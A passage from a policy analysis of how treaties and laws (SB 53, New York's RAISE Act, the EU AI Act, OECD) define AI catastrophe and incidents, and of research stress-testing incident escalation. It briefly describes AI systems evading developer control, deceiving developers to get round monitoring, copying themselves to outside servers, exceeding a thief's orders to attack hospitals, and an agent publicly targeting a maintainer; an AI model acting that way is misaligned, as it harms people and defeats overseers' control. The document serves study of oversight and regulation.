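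The articles apply to slow disasters such as drought and sea-level rise, but the Commission meant to exclude political and economic crises. It was concerned with how losing property affects people, and deliberately left out economic loss in general. The articles would therefore probably not cover a market crash caused by trading algorithms. They would probably also exclude most of gradual disempowerment, since for years it would look like an economic change.

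States may soon turn the Commission's draft into binding law. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly decided in December 2024 to conclude a treaty on the subject by the end of 2027. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* lists a three-week conference in Manila from 25 January 2027, and two more weeks in August if the delegates need them. A preparatory committee met around the start of September 2026. The United Nations' *Proposals for amendments* lists more than forty submissions, including one that the United States sent after that meeting, so the definition could still change. The Commission took up the topic in 2007, so even a treaty that assigns no blame for disasters will have taken about twenty years.

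Two of the objections would almost certainly come up again in talks on AI. China objected in its *Proposed amendments to the draft articles on the protection of persons* that the text doesn't specify who decides whether a disaster is "seriously disrupting the functioning of society", or how. It also doubted that the wording excludes political and economic crises. The United States called the definition "overbroad and problematic" because a reader could apply it to armed conflict. The Commission maintains that armed conflict is not in itself a disaster, and that the laws of war take precedence over its articles where those laws govern the response.

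China wants to go further and exclude "armed conflict and situations related to armed conflict", because two sets of rules would be hard to apply at once. In an AI treaty, this would exclude a case where AI helps to start a war by making a state's submarines easy to find. The words "situations related to" might exclude more. A government whose cyber unit had released an AI agent into a rival's power grid could decline to discuss the operation by saying it was related to an armed conflict.

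### Attaching measures to adjectives

Words such as "widespread" and "large-scale" come without numbers in all these definitions. In the 1976 convention on hostile environmental modification, known as ENMOD, negotiators attached rough measures to some of them. The parties undertake not to make hostile use, against one another, of techniques "having widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". The techniques are ones that deliberately manipulate natural processes, for instance to cause an earthquake or change the weather. Understandings in the negotiating record explain the three adjectives:

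- widespread: covering an area of several hundred square kilometres
- long-lasting: continuing for months, or about a season
- severe: seriously or significantly disrupting or harming human life, natural and economic resources or other assets

Because the list uses "or", any one of the three is enough. In Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, the rule against damaging the natural environment in war refers to "widespread, long-term and severe" damage, so all three conditions must apply. Lawyers usually measure "long-term" there in decades. The choice between "and" and "or" would matter at least as much for AI. An attack that shut down emergency services in five countries for two days would be widespread and severe, but not long-term.

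Putting the measures in a separate record keeps the treaty short, but a party can dispute the record's legal weight. ENMOD's negotiators also stated that their definitions applied only to that convention, so an AI treaty that borrowed "widespread" without explaining it could not rely on ENMOD's measure of several hundred square kilometres. That measure would suit an AI treaty badly, since the failure of a cloud computing service has no obvious area. Drafters might do better to count the countries affected, the people without an essential service and the hours it was down. They would also have to define "severe" more precisely than ENMOD's negotiators, who gave no number for it.

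ENMOD's measures of harm are more useful for AI than the ban they belong to. The ban covers only deliberate, hostile use, so it matches just one of the four pathways, misuse, and only misuse by states. For example, a peaceful rainmaking experiment that flooded a city would not breach it.

### Defining a weapon by its purpose

The negotiators of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention wanted to ban agents that scientists had not yet discovered or made, which a list could not do. They instead banned germs and toxins, whatever their origin, "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention likewise treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and their types and quantities fit that purpose.

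The criterion has worked well for new and unlisted substances. Chlorine is too widely used in industry to be listed as a weapon, but filling a bomb with it to poison people makes it a chemical weapon. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists did not include Novichoks. The parties added them the following year, although the criterion already made it illegal to use one as a weapon.

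An AI treaty could copy this by banning AI systems "of types and with capabilities" that have no peaceful justification. But the most advanced systems are general-purpose, so nearly every capability has one. A model that finds weaknesses in software, for example, helps people repair it as well as break into it. With chemicals, quantity is evidence of purpose, because a laboratory that tests antidotes needs grams of a nerve agent, while an army needs tonnes. Models are easy to copy, so the number of copies is much weaker evidence. Inspectors would have to look for other signs, such as whether someone had removed a model's safeguards or trained it on a particular country's power stations.

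The bans on chemical and biological weapons do not cover accidents. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, but the plant used its chemicals for industry, so they would not have counted as chemical weapons under the later Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The secret weapons programme behind the leak violated the Biological Weapons Convention, but the leak itself did not. If the same leak had come from a lawful vaccine laboratory, there would have been no violation of the ban.

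Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on bad meat, and the Russian government acknowledged the military origin only in 1992. Such a delay would matter under the convention because its parties promise emergency help only if the UN Security Council decides that a violation has exposed a state to danger. A country with a strange epidemic would need to know that the disease was deliberate, and then avoid a veto by a permanent member, before anyone owed it help. Drafters of an AI treaty should be wary of making assistance depend on such a finding.

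A purpose test would cover little besides misuse. In the case of the stolen model that attacked hospitals, it would cover the thief's intent but not the developer, who built the model for ordinary work. It would cover the model's decision to exceed its orders only if the treaty also specified that an AI system can have a purpose of its own. It would not cover the security programs that spread the damage, because they all had peaceful purposes.

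### A listed activity and harm across a border

The Soviet government did not announce the April 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl for two days, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout first. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It covers accidents that involve listed facilities or activities, such as reactors, waste sites and shipments of nuclear fuel, and that have released or are likely to release radioactive material. The convention applies only if the accident has caused or may cause a release across a border that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

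The words "likely", "may" and "could" allow officials to send a warning before anyone has measured harm abroad. The convention's weakness is that it sets no dose or quantity, so the state that had the accident judges for itself what is significant. The facts it must report include the "assumed or established cause", as far as it then knows it. Officials can therefore send a warning before they know the cause and report it later, and an AI treaty would need to allow the same.

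States "may notify" one another of other nuclear accidents under a separate, voluntary clause. This clause allows for reports of accidents involving nuclear weapons, which the compulsory list omits. All five recognized nuclear-weapon states have declared that they intend to report such accidents. Governments would probably resist compulsory reports about military AI in the same way, and a voluntary clause might be the most they would accept. It is hard to be confident that they would use it in a crisis with a rival.

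The 1992 Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents, negotiated through the UN's regional commission for Europe, applies a similar method to chemicals. It defines an industrial accident as "an event resulting from an uncontrolled development" in an activity involving hazardous substances. An annex lists the substances and the quantities above which the main duties apply. The accident must be able to cause serious effects in another country, including indirect or delayed effects.

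The industrial wording, "uncontrolled development", would suit AI better than "accident" does. It applies whether or not anyone was at fault, so it would cover emergent behaviour and an operator's mistake, as well as sabotage that can start an uncontrolled development. The nuclear convention leaves "accident" undefined, and a government might argue that a deliberate attack isn't one. But the industrial wording would not cover an attack in which the AI system did exactly what the attacker wanted, since he never lost control of it.

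The list of substances is harder to copy. Regulators who want an AI equivalent of tonnage usually suggest the amount of computing used to train a model. A tonne of chlorine is as poisonous now as it was in 1992, but developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount of computing, so a fixed figure would soon be out of date. The industrial convention also excludes military installations and accidental releases of genetically modified organisms. An AI treaty with a military exclusion would not cover some of the systems its parties most feared.

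An AI model is also harder to assign to one country than a chemical plant is. A developer in one country may build a model that a thief in a second runs on servers in a third. The nuclear convention covers the activities of a state and of people and companies "under its jurisdiction or control". In an AI treaty, that phrase could oblige all three governments to send a warning. Duplicate warnings would do no harm, but the treaty would need a rule for dividing claims for damages among the three states.

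Systemic interaction would mostly not be covered. The security programs in the hospital case were small commercial products, which no sensible list of dangerous activities would include. A catastrophe confined to one country would not be covered either, however many people it killed. The Commission's 2016 articles, by contrast, apply to disasters within a single state.

### Risk before anything has happened

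A duty to prevent catastrophe needs a definition of risk, and the International Law Commission wrote one in 2001, in its articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles cover lawful activities that risk significant harm to other countries. The Commission defined that risk to include both "a high probability of causing significant transboundary harm" and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm".

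The definition covers both likely harm and unlikely harm on a much larger scale because the two can have the same expected toll. A plant with a one-in-two chance of killing 100 people abroad has an expected toll of 50 deaths, as does a project with a one-in-100,000 chance of killing 5 million. A regulator who considered only likely harm would stop the plant and ignore the project. The definition leaves out activities with a very low probability of harm that is merely significant.

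This wording is the most useful in any of these texts for the preventive part of an AI treaty, because it lets a state restrict a project even if its makers sincerely expect it to go well. It also covers both accidents and emergent behaviour without distinguishing between them. Its weakness is that it depends on estimating a probability. Engineers can estimate the chance that a dam will burst from the history of dams, but there is no comparable record for advanced AI, and experts' estimates differ enormously. A government could accept the definition and still claim that there was no chance of disaster. How much care a state must then take is governed by a separate body of law on due diligence.

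The Commission limited the articles to harm that activities cause "through their physical consequences". It wanted to keep the subject manageable and to exclude harm from monetary and social policy. Its commentary gives the example of a weapons stockpile. The articles cover the risk that the stockpile will blow up, because that risk comes from the physical nature of explosives, but not the chance that an army will later use the weapons in a war.

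It's unclear which side of that line an AI system would fall on. An agent that opens the circuit breakers of a neighbouring country's grid has obvious physical effects. But the files that make up a model are harmless in storage, and a government could compare them to the weapons in the stockpile, which are dangerous only if somebody uses them. If drafters want to use the Commission's definition of risk for AI, they should probably replace the physical limit with "through the operation or release of an AI system". They would still need to decide separately whether to cover harm that spreads through markets or through what people believe, since many governments would be reluctant to let a treaty on AI extend to their economic policy.

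### An open event and someone to decide

Governments used lists of diseases in international health rules for more than half a century before abandoning the lists. Phelan and Gostin (2025) trace this history in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*. The rules that the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 1951 covered six diseases. By 1981 only plague, cholera and yellow fever remained. Member states called for a revision in 1995, as air travel grew and new threats appeared, but completed it only in 2005, after the SARS epidemic had shown that the old rules could do little about a new disease.

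The International Health Regulations of 2005 cover all health hazards. They define disease as an illness or medical condition, "irrespective of origin or source", that could significantly harm people. An "event" includes any occurrence that creates a potential for disease, even if nobody has fallen ill. An epidemic that someone designed with the help of AI would already come under these rules, even without proof that AI was involved.

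A government decides whether to notify WHO by using a flow chart in Annex 2. A single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza always requires a report. For other events, including those of unknown cause, officials ask four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

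A government must notify WHO if it answers "yes" to at least two of the questions in the chart. It has 48 hours to assess an urgent report, then 24 hours to notify WHO if the assessment requires it. If it lacks the information to complete the chart, it should still consult WHO.

The questions would apply to AI with little change. Officials could ask whether the harm was serious, whether the system's behaviour was unexpected, whether the problem could spread to systems abroad, and whether other countries were likely to cut their connections. On the night of the hospital attack, they could answer "yes" to at least two without knowing about the thief. A short list of events that always require a report might include an AI agent copying itself to servers outside its developer's control. The method would cover misuse, accidents and emergent behaviour, and systemic interaction when it happens quickly,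 but it would still miss gradual disempowerment.

After notification, WHO's Director-General decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern", defined as an extraordinary event "which is determined" to pose a risk to other states through the spread of disease and potentially to need a coordinated response. If the state where the event is happening doesn't agree within 48 hours, the Director-General can still declare an emergency after hearing a committee of experts. This procedure settles who decides, which is the question China raised about the disaster articles.

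WHO can still declare an emergency late. It learned of the West African Ebola epidemic in March 2014 but didn't declare an emergency until August. In January 2020, its committee was divided over the new coronavirus, and the declaration came a week later. If an AI system were spreading at the speed of software, countries would need warnings before any declaration. The health rules allow for this, since a state's duty to notify WHO begins with its own assessment. WHO may also act on reports from other sources, ask the government to verify them within 24 hours, and share what it knows with other countries if the government refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough.

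Deliberate releases were the hardest point in the 2005 negotiations. Some governments wanted the rules to name them, while others feared that WHO would become a weapons inspector. The compromise required governments to share information about any "unexpected or unusual" event, "irrespective of origin or source". When the United States accepted the Regulations, it recorded its understanding that this duty covered natural, accidental and deliberate releases of biological, chemical or radioactive material. Iran objected that the negotiators had declined to adopt that reading. WHO's *International Health Regulations* summarizes the duty as applying to events "regardless of their origin or source".

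The American reading seems closer to the literal text, since "irrespective of origin" is hard to reconcile with an exception for deliberate acts. The vagueness let governments with opposite views accept the same text, and it spares the official on duty from deciding whether an outbreak was an attack. But it also gives a state under suspicion an argument for withholding evidence when others most want it.

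Governments amended the Regulations in 2024 to add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The event must first qualify as an international emergency and come from a communicable disease. Four further conditions all have to apply:

- wide geographical spread to and within several states
- demand beyond the capacity of their health systems
- substantial social or economic disruption
- a need for rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies

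For spread, capacity and disruption, a high risk is enough. An AI treaty could set separate thresholds for warnings and exceptional measures in the same way. Governments rejected a proposed lower level, an "early action alert" for events that fell short of an emergency. Such a level would probably be more valuable for AI, because a warning that an agent has escaped may be most useful before the agent has hurt anyone.

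The new definition does not bind every party. Eleven governments, including those of the United States, Germany and Canada, rejected the 2024 amendments, some only until their parliaments could approve the changes. When the amended text took effect in September 2025, it applied to 182 of the 196 parties. If the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, the declaration's legal effect is uncertain in a country that never accepted the term.

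## Laws in force: how AI catastrophe is defined, and how the wording fared in tests

Unlike the drafters of those treaties, several legislatures have written definitions with AI in mind. California and New York define "catastrophic risk" from AI in statute. The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" and "serious incident", and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, has defined AI incidents and hazards for others to adopt. The state and EU laws bind companies rather than governments, so none could serve as a treaty definition unchanged. Negotiators would probably still borrow from them, but researchers have already found places where the wording fails.

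### California's definition, clause by clause

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It applies to companies that train "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" and follow it. The definition of that term, as it appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has six parts, and a risk must satisfy all of them:

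- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- It comes from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model.
- That activity will "materially contribute" to the harm.
- The harm is large: over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property damage and losses above $1 billion.
- The harm arises from "a single incident".
- In that incident, the model does one of three listed things.

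The model may give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it may carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user.

The word "foreseeable" suits a law about planning, since a company can only plan for what it can foresee. But the Act also uses this definition in its list of incidents that companies must report, where the word fits less well. Emergent behaviour is unforeseen by definition, so a developer whose model did something entirely new could argue that no catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, had materialised. This argument would be weak for the best-known dangers, because the legislature named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss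 of control in the Act's opening findings.

The phrase "materially contribute" prevents a company from escaping the definition by showing that a criminal also played a part, though the Act does not specify how large a contribution has to be. The word "storage" is also useful because it covers a model that thieves copy from a badly protected server.

Summaries of the law often shorten the effects threshold to "50 deaths". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) does so, as does the comparison table in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The statute also covers serious injuries, so an incident that badly injured 51 people and killed nobody would be large enough. Property includes intangible property, which may cover destroyed data. A fall in the value of shares does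 not count, so the 2010 flash crash would not have met the threshold on that loss alone. Wages and output lost in a long blackout might not count either, because they are not obviously damage to property.

The list of conduct makes this a cause-specific definition. Help with weapons of mass destruction is misuse, and evading control is mostly emergent behaviour, but ordinary accidents are largely missing. Suppose a model that prepares drug orders, with a pharmacist checking its work, makes a dosing error that kills 60 patients. The definition would not cover those deaths, because the model did not help with a weapon, do anything like murder or evade control. The definition also omits a cyberattack in which a person closely supervises the model at each step, however many people it kills. It covers systemic interaction only if one of the models involved does something on the list. If several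 companies' grid-balancing agents reacted to one another and blacked out half a continent, the definition might not apply, because each agent might have been working as intended.

The comparison with human crimes is also hard to apply, because murder normally requires a particular state of mind and the Act gives no method for deciding whether a model had one.

The definition has three exclusions. The first covers risk from information that is already publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. The second covers risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". The third covers harm from a frontier model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. In a treaty, each party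 would want the government exclusion for itself, and together those exclusions would remove most military AI from the definition.

### Fifty people or ten million

SB 53's casualty threshold of 50 people is 200,000 times smaller than the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic were sure would make a disaster a global catastrophe. Its property damage threshold of $1 billion is 10,000 times smaller than their figure of $10 trillion.

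The Act gives no reason for choosing 50, though its other provisions suggest several. Companies can accept a low threshold because the Act's duties are light. Large developers must publish their plans, summarize their risk assessments and report incidents, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A threshold of 10 million deaths would also make the Act useless for learning from incidents, because companies would have nothing to report until a disaster too large for any state office to manage.

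Prevention is also a reason to set a low death threshold. An engineer who tests whether a model can help somebody release a germ can't easily tell help that would kill 60 people from help that would kill 6 million. The instructions might be much the same, and the death toll would depend on the germ, the weather and the hospitals.

A low threshold also avoids some arguments about counting. In the invented case of the stolen model, the threshold was 1,000 deaths, so the parties disputed whether the 4,800 deaths from the spreading shutdown counted. They could avoid that dispute under California's threshold, because the 200 deaths at the directly attacked hospitals are enough to meet it. The model also attacked the hospitals' supplier without the thief's orders, which fits the clause on unsupervised cyberattacks.

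A treaty could use a threshold as low as 51 injuries for warnings, but states would be unlikely to accept it for intrusive measures such as foreign inspections, because a single factory explosion can injure that many people.

### What a developer must report

SB 53 has a second definition for events that have already happened. A "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

- somebody gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or bodily injury results
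- harm results from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. The developer may amend it later. The report doesn't have to identify the root cause, which is sensible for a first report.

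Only the deception clause applies before anyone has suffered harm. According to the committee's analysis, legislators limited certain kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm" to answer the bill's opponents. The effect is clearest for theft. If thieves copied the most capable model in the world, its developer would have no duty under this Act to report the theft until somebody was hurt. Even then, the developer might not know about the harm. If the thieves used the model to destroy a hospital's records, for example, the hospital's staff would have no reason to connect the loss with a theft at an AI company.

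The Act does not define "loss of control", and researchers disagree about what the phrase covers, so its legal meaning is also unsettled. The Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The effects thresholds and the list of conduct have no regular review.

### New York and the intervening human

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has nearly the same text but a different legislative history. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and later signed amendments that replaced it. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) gives the date of the second signing as 27 March 2026. The Act is not yet in operation, and enforcement begins on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

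The original used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. An earlier print of the bill (6953-A, New York State Senate) required a developer's activities to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. Its list of conduct was broader than California's in one respect, because it covered any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, so a model that killed through something like recklessness might have qualified.

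Under that print, harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" did not count as a result of the developer's activities unless those activities made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The legislature dropped this clause when it repealed the whole article and substituted one that uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also notes.

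Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, a large developer may still assert that another "person, entity, or factor" is responsible for the harm, but this provision has moved from the definition to the section on violations. Under the earlier wording, a company could have argued that a hacker's decision broke the chain of causes, so there was no critical harm for the Act to address. Under the new wording, a hacker's intervention doesn't by itself take an incident out of the definition, and the company can argue about blame afterwards. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, saw this as a way to soften liability, because a company that reports can separate what it controlled from what third parties controlled.

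A treaty could use the same arrangement to ease governments' fear that issuing a warning would count as admitting liability, since under the clause they could still make any argument about responsibility later.

New York's deadline is also better drafted than California's. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. The second condition prevents a company from delaying its report by putting off its conclusion.

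In the earlier print of New York's Act, a reportable "safety incident" included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. Each counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whether or not anyone was hurt. The amended Act uses California's list instead, so in New York too, a theft of weights is not reportable until somebody is injured.

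### Europe's two terms and the OECD's

The EU's AI Act separates risk from event more clearly. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most powerful general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the European market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on those models. The definition has no numerical threshold or list of conduct. It covers all four pathways, including systemic interaction, if the risk comes from the models' advanced capabilities. A company cannot test precisely whether a risk meets this definition, so the definition suits risk assessments but would be a poor trigger for an urgent duty.

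Article 3(49) defines the event. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a review of how laws and databases treat AI incidents, quote it in full. A serious incident is a malfunction, or another incident with an AI system, which "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
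- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death meets the definition, and the words "directly or indirectly" make the causal link looser than California's. If an AI tool misses a tumour on a scan, a doctor who trusts it sends the patient home, and the patient dies, the tool has indirectly led to the death even though the doctor made the decision. Taken literally, "indirectly" has no obvious limit, and a treaty that used it for compensation would invite claims for harm connected to an AI system only through a very long chain of events.

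The Act's reporting rules allow for uncertainty about cause. Under Article 73, a provider must report an incident once it establishes a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other cases. The European Commission's draft reporting template takes the same approach. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it starts with simple questions such as "What is the likely cause?" and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report.

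The word "irreversible" can make the infrastructure clause hard to apply. A company could say that a four-day blackout, though serious, was never irreversible because the power came back. The report is due on the second day, when it may not yet be clear whether the disruption is irreversible.

The OECD defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from the way people develop or use "one or more AI systems" or from a malfunction in them. The harms resemble the EU's list but need not be serious, and they include breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. The most useful phrases for a treaty are "series of events", which covers harm that accumulates, and "one or more", which covers harm that arises between systems. Neither kind of harm fits easily into California's "single incident". The drawback of this breadth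 is that the definition also covers a photograph used without permission.

The OECD uses the word "hazard" for harm that has not happened yet. A serious AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" death, serious damage or comparable harm. The last harm listed is disruption of a community or society that may exceed "its capacity to cope using its own resources", wording close to the disaster definitions in the relief treaties.

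| Definition | Effects threshold | Causal link | Listed conduct | Met before harm occurs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property, in a single incident | "Materially contribute" | Three kinds | Yes, it is a risk |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, critical safety incident | One death or injury for theft or loss of control | "Results in", "causing" | Four kinds | Only for deception |
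| Earlier RAISE print, critical harm | At least 100 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion | "Caused or materially enabled" | Two kinds | No |
| EU, systemic risk | Significant effect, no number | Arises from high-impact capabilities | None | Yes, it is a risk |
| EU, serious incident | One death, or serious harm of other kinds | "Directly or indirectly leads to" | None | No |
| OECD, AI incident | Any harm of a listed type | "Directly or indirectly leads to" | None | No |
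| OECD, serious AI hazard | Serious harm of a listed type | "Could plausibly lead to" | None | Yes |

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Whether such definitions would work in practice is partly an empirical matter. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to find out by building a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and then working through ten incidents with it. The procedure has eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

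1. AI was a causal factor, with a stated level of confidence.
2. The incident does not fall in an excluded field, such as military use.
3. It is one of a few types that call for escalation at once, even without harm: help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of model weights, or loss of the developer's control.
4. It shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case the assessor treats them as a group.
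5. The harm belongs to a recognized category and reaches at least level 4 on a five-level scale of severity.
6. Containing it requires cooperation between countries.
7. It does permanent damage in one country that has effects in others.
8. It is a near miss that reveals a weakness relevant elsewhere.

The third criterion is modelled on the international health rules, which include a short list of cases that must always be reported. For each incident, the researchers worked out whether the procedure would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result changed.

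Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no international response:

- Escalated: a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign that used an AI coding tool; mass production of sexualized fake images with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; a set of Russian influence operations; and a network of websites that planted Russian disinformation in AI training data.
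- Alert: an exposed database on a platform for AI agents; and an AI agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work.
- Discarded: an alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military target selection with AI; and a case in which OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting.

The procedure worked best when a severe event began suddenly and AI's part in it was easy to identify. These would also be the easiest cases to handle under a treaty.

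The first criterion leaves open the problem that a treaty most needs to solve, because an assessor has to decide whether AI was a cause before considering how bad the incident is or how far it might spread. Nobody had confirmed any AI involvement in the ricin case, so it failed this step. That may have been right, since the Indian authorities had already stopped the plot. But if the plot had left thousands of people ill and investigators were still unsure about AI, applying the step strictly could have excluded it too. The confidence levels might prevent this if "possible" were enough to pass. A treaty that used the procedure would need to make that explicit, at least for warnings.

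Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible criteria and rejected the motive of whoever was behind an incident, because assessors don't need it to decide on escalation and can rarely establish it in the first hours. Their procedure therefore depends only on whether AI contributed to the incident, not on whether the incident was misuse or an accident.

The results need some caution because the researchers tested their own procedure, chose the incidents and judged the outcomes themselves. They acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every type of AI risk and that other assessors might judge differently. For example, nobody had identified the operator of the agent that targeted the software maintainer, or the model behind it. A stricter assessor might have called that loss of control and escalated at once.

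Gomez and colleagues are also inconsistent about two of the five escalations. They write that the fake images and the psychological harm led to escalation because each reached the required severity after grouping. But they also report that neither reached level 4 in any category when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the procedure had no way to combine these scores. Under its own rules, the procedure might therefore have escalated only three incidents. This strengthens the paper's argument that severity scales handle psychological harm badly, but weakens the claim that the procedure caught these cases.

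### Four ways to miss an incident

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado (2026) identify four patterns that lead to under-detection, based on the exercise and a reading of SB 53 and the AI Act. They compared the laws' wording with their own criteria but did not test either law on the ten incidents, so the patterns are well-founded criticisms of drafting rather than measured failure rates.

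Some definitions require confirmed harm even for dangers that call for action beforehand. A developer can see that somebody has stolen its model, or that a user is getting help with a nerve agent, but it can't see what the thief or user then does abroad. Gomez and colleagues would allow escalation before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage.

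Severe harm can also be missed when each incident is assessed alone. Grok's users produced about 6,700 sexualized images an hour at the peak. An assessor might give one image a severity of 2 or 3 out of 5, so no incident would count as severe under a law that treats each image separately. The counterfactual test for causation also fails at that scale, because nobody can establish for each interaction whether the harm would have occurred without AI. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, known as DORA, offer a remedy by requiring banks to add together related incidents that have the same root cause.

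Thresholds can also be impractical to apply. Before a company can report an infringement of EU obligations on fundamental rights, it must know which obligations exist, what infringes each one and what an infringement looks like in its own data. Gomez and colleagues place SB 53 at the opposite extreme, with numerical thresholds that are clear but too high to capture moderate incidents. DORA again falls in between, with several modest thresholds, including more than 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, two or more EU countries affected, and more than €100,000 in losses. Similar thresholds would suit an AI treaty, because an operator can check most of them within a day.

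The last pattern is what Gomez and colleagues call standing conditions, which are continuing harms, usually slight for each person, that affect a very large population and have no clear beginning or end. Citing OpenAI's figures, they say about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They also cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, in which researchers found severe potential for "disempowerment" in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Because the people affected live in many countries, these harms always meet a test for cross-border spread. If officials treat that as a trigger, it is always active, and if they don't, nothing prompts them to act.

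Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring such conditions against a tolerance, as banks do with fraud, which they investigate when losses rise above an agreed level. For AI, regulators would agree on categories of harm, collect data continuously, and then require a report when the rate of harm jumps or keeps rising. Developers hold almost all of the data, and it isn't yet comparable because OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things. Without common rules, each company would in effect decide for itself what rate is normal.

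A treaty could require states to track how far essential services depend on AI and to consult when that dependence passes an agreed level. This is probably the most useful suggestion so far for gradual disempowerment, but the first baseline would be hard to negotiate, and dependence that grew slowly enough might never produce a jump.

Some harms produce no signal in a developer's data. Gomez and Machado point out that intelligence agencies and journalists, rather than AI companies, detected the state-run influence campaigns. A treaty that relied only on reports from developers would have missed them.

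### Comparing the criticism with the statute

Gomez and colleagues' account of SB 53 is right in its main point but cites the wrong section. They write that theft of model weights becomes a critical safety incident only if it leads to "death, bodily injury, or property damage", citing section 1107 of the Labor Code, which belongs to the Act's chapter on whistleblowers. The reporting duty depends on a separate list in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, which counts theft only if it leads to death or bodily injury, not property damage.

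Because of this difference, if a stolen model destroyed $200 million worth of data and hurt nobody, the developer would have no duty to report it. The wider wording in the whistleblower chapter helps determine which employees are legally protected, since the protection covers staff who handle the risk of such incidents. The law that companies must follow is therefore narrower than Gomez and colleagues describe, which strengthens their criticism of it.

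They are also right that only the deception clause can require an incident report when no harm has occurred. But SB 53 also gives the state early information by requiring large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. An official might learn from a summary that a model had become dangerous, without learning of any particular event.

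The high thresholds they criticize, more than 50 people or $1 billion, apply to catastrophic risk, but a single injury is enough to make a theft or a loss of control reportable. Their example of a cyber breach that causes psychological harm to 10,000 users still meets neither test, because psychological harm is probably not "bodily injury".

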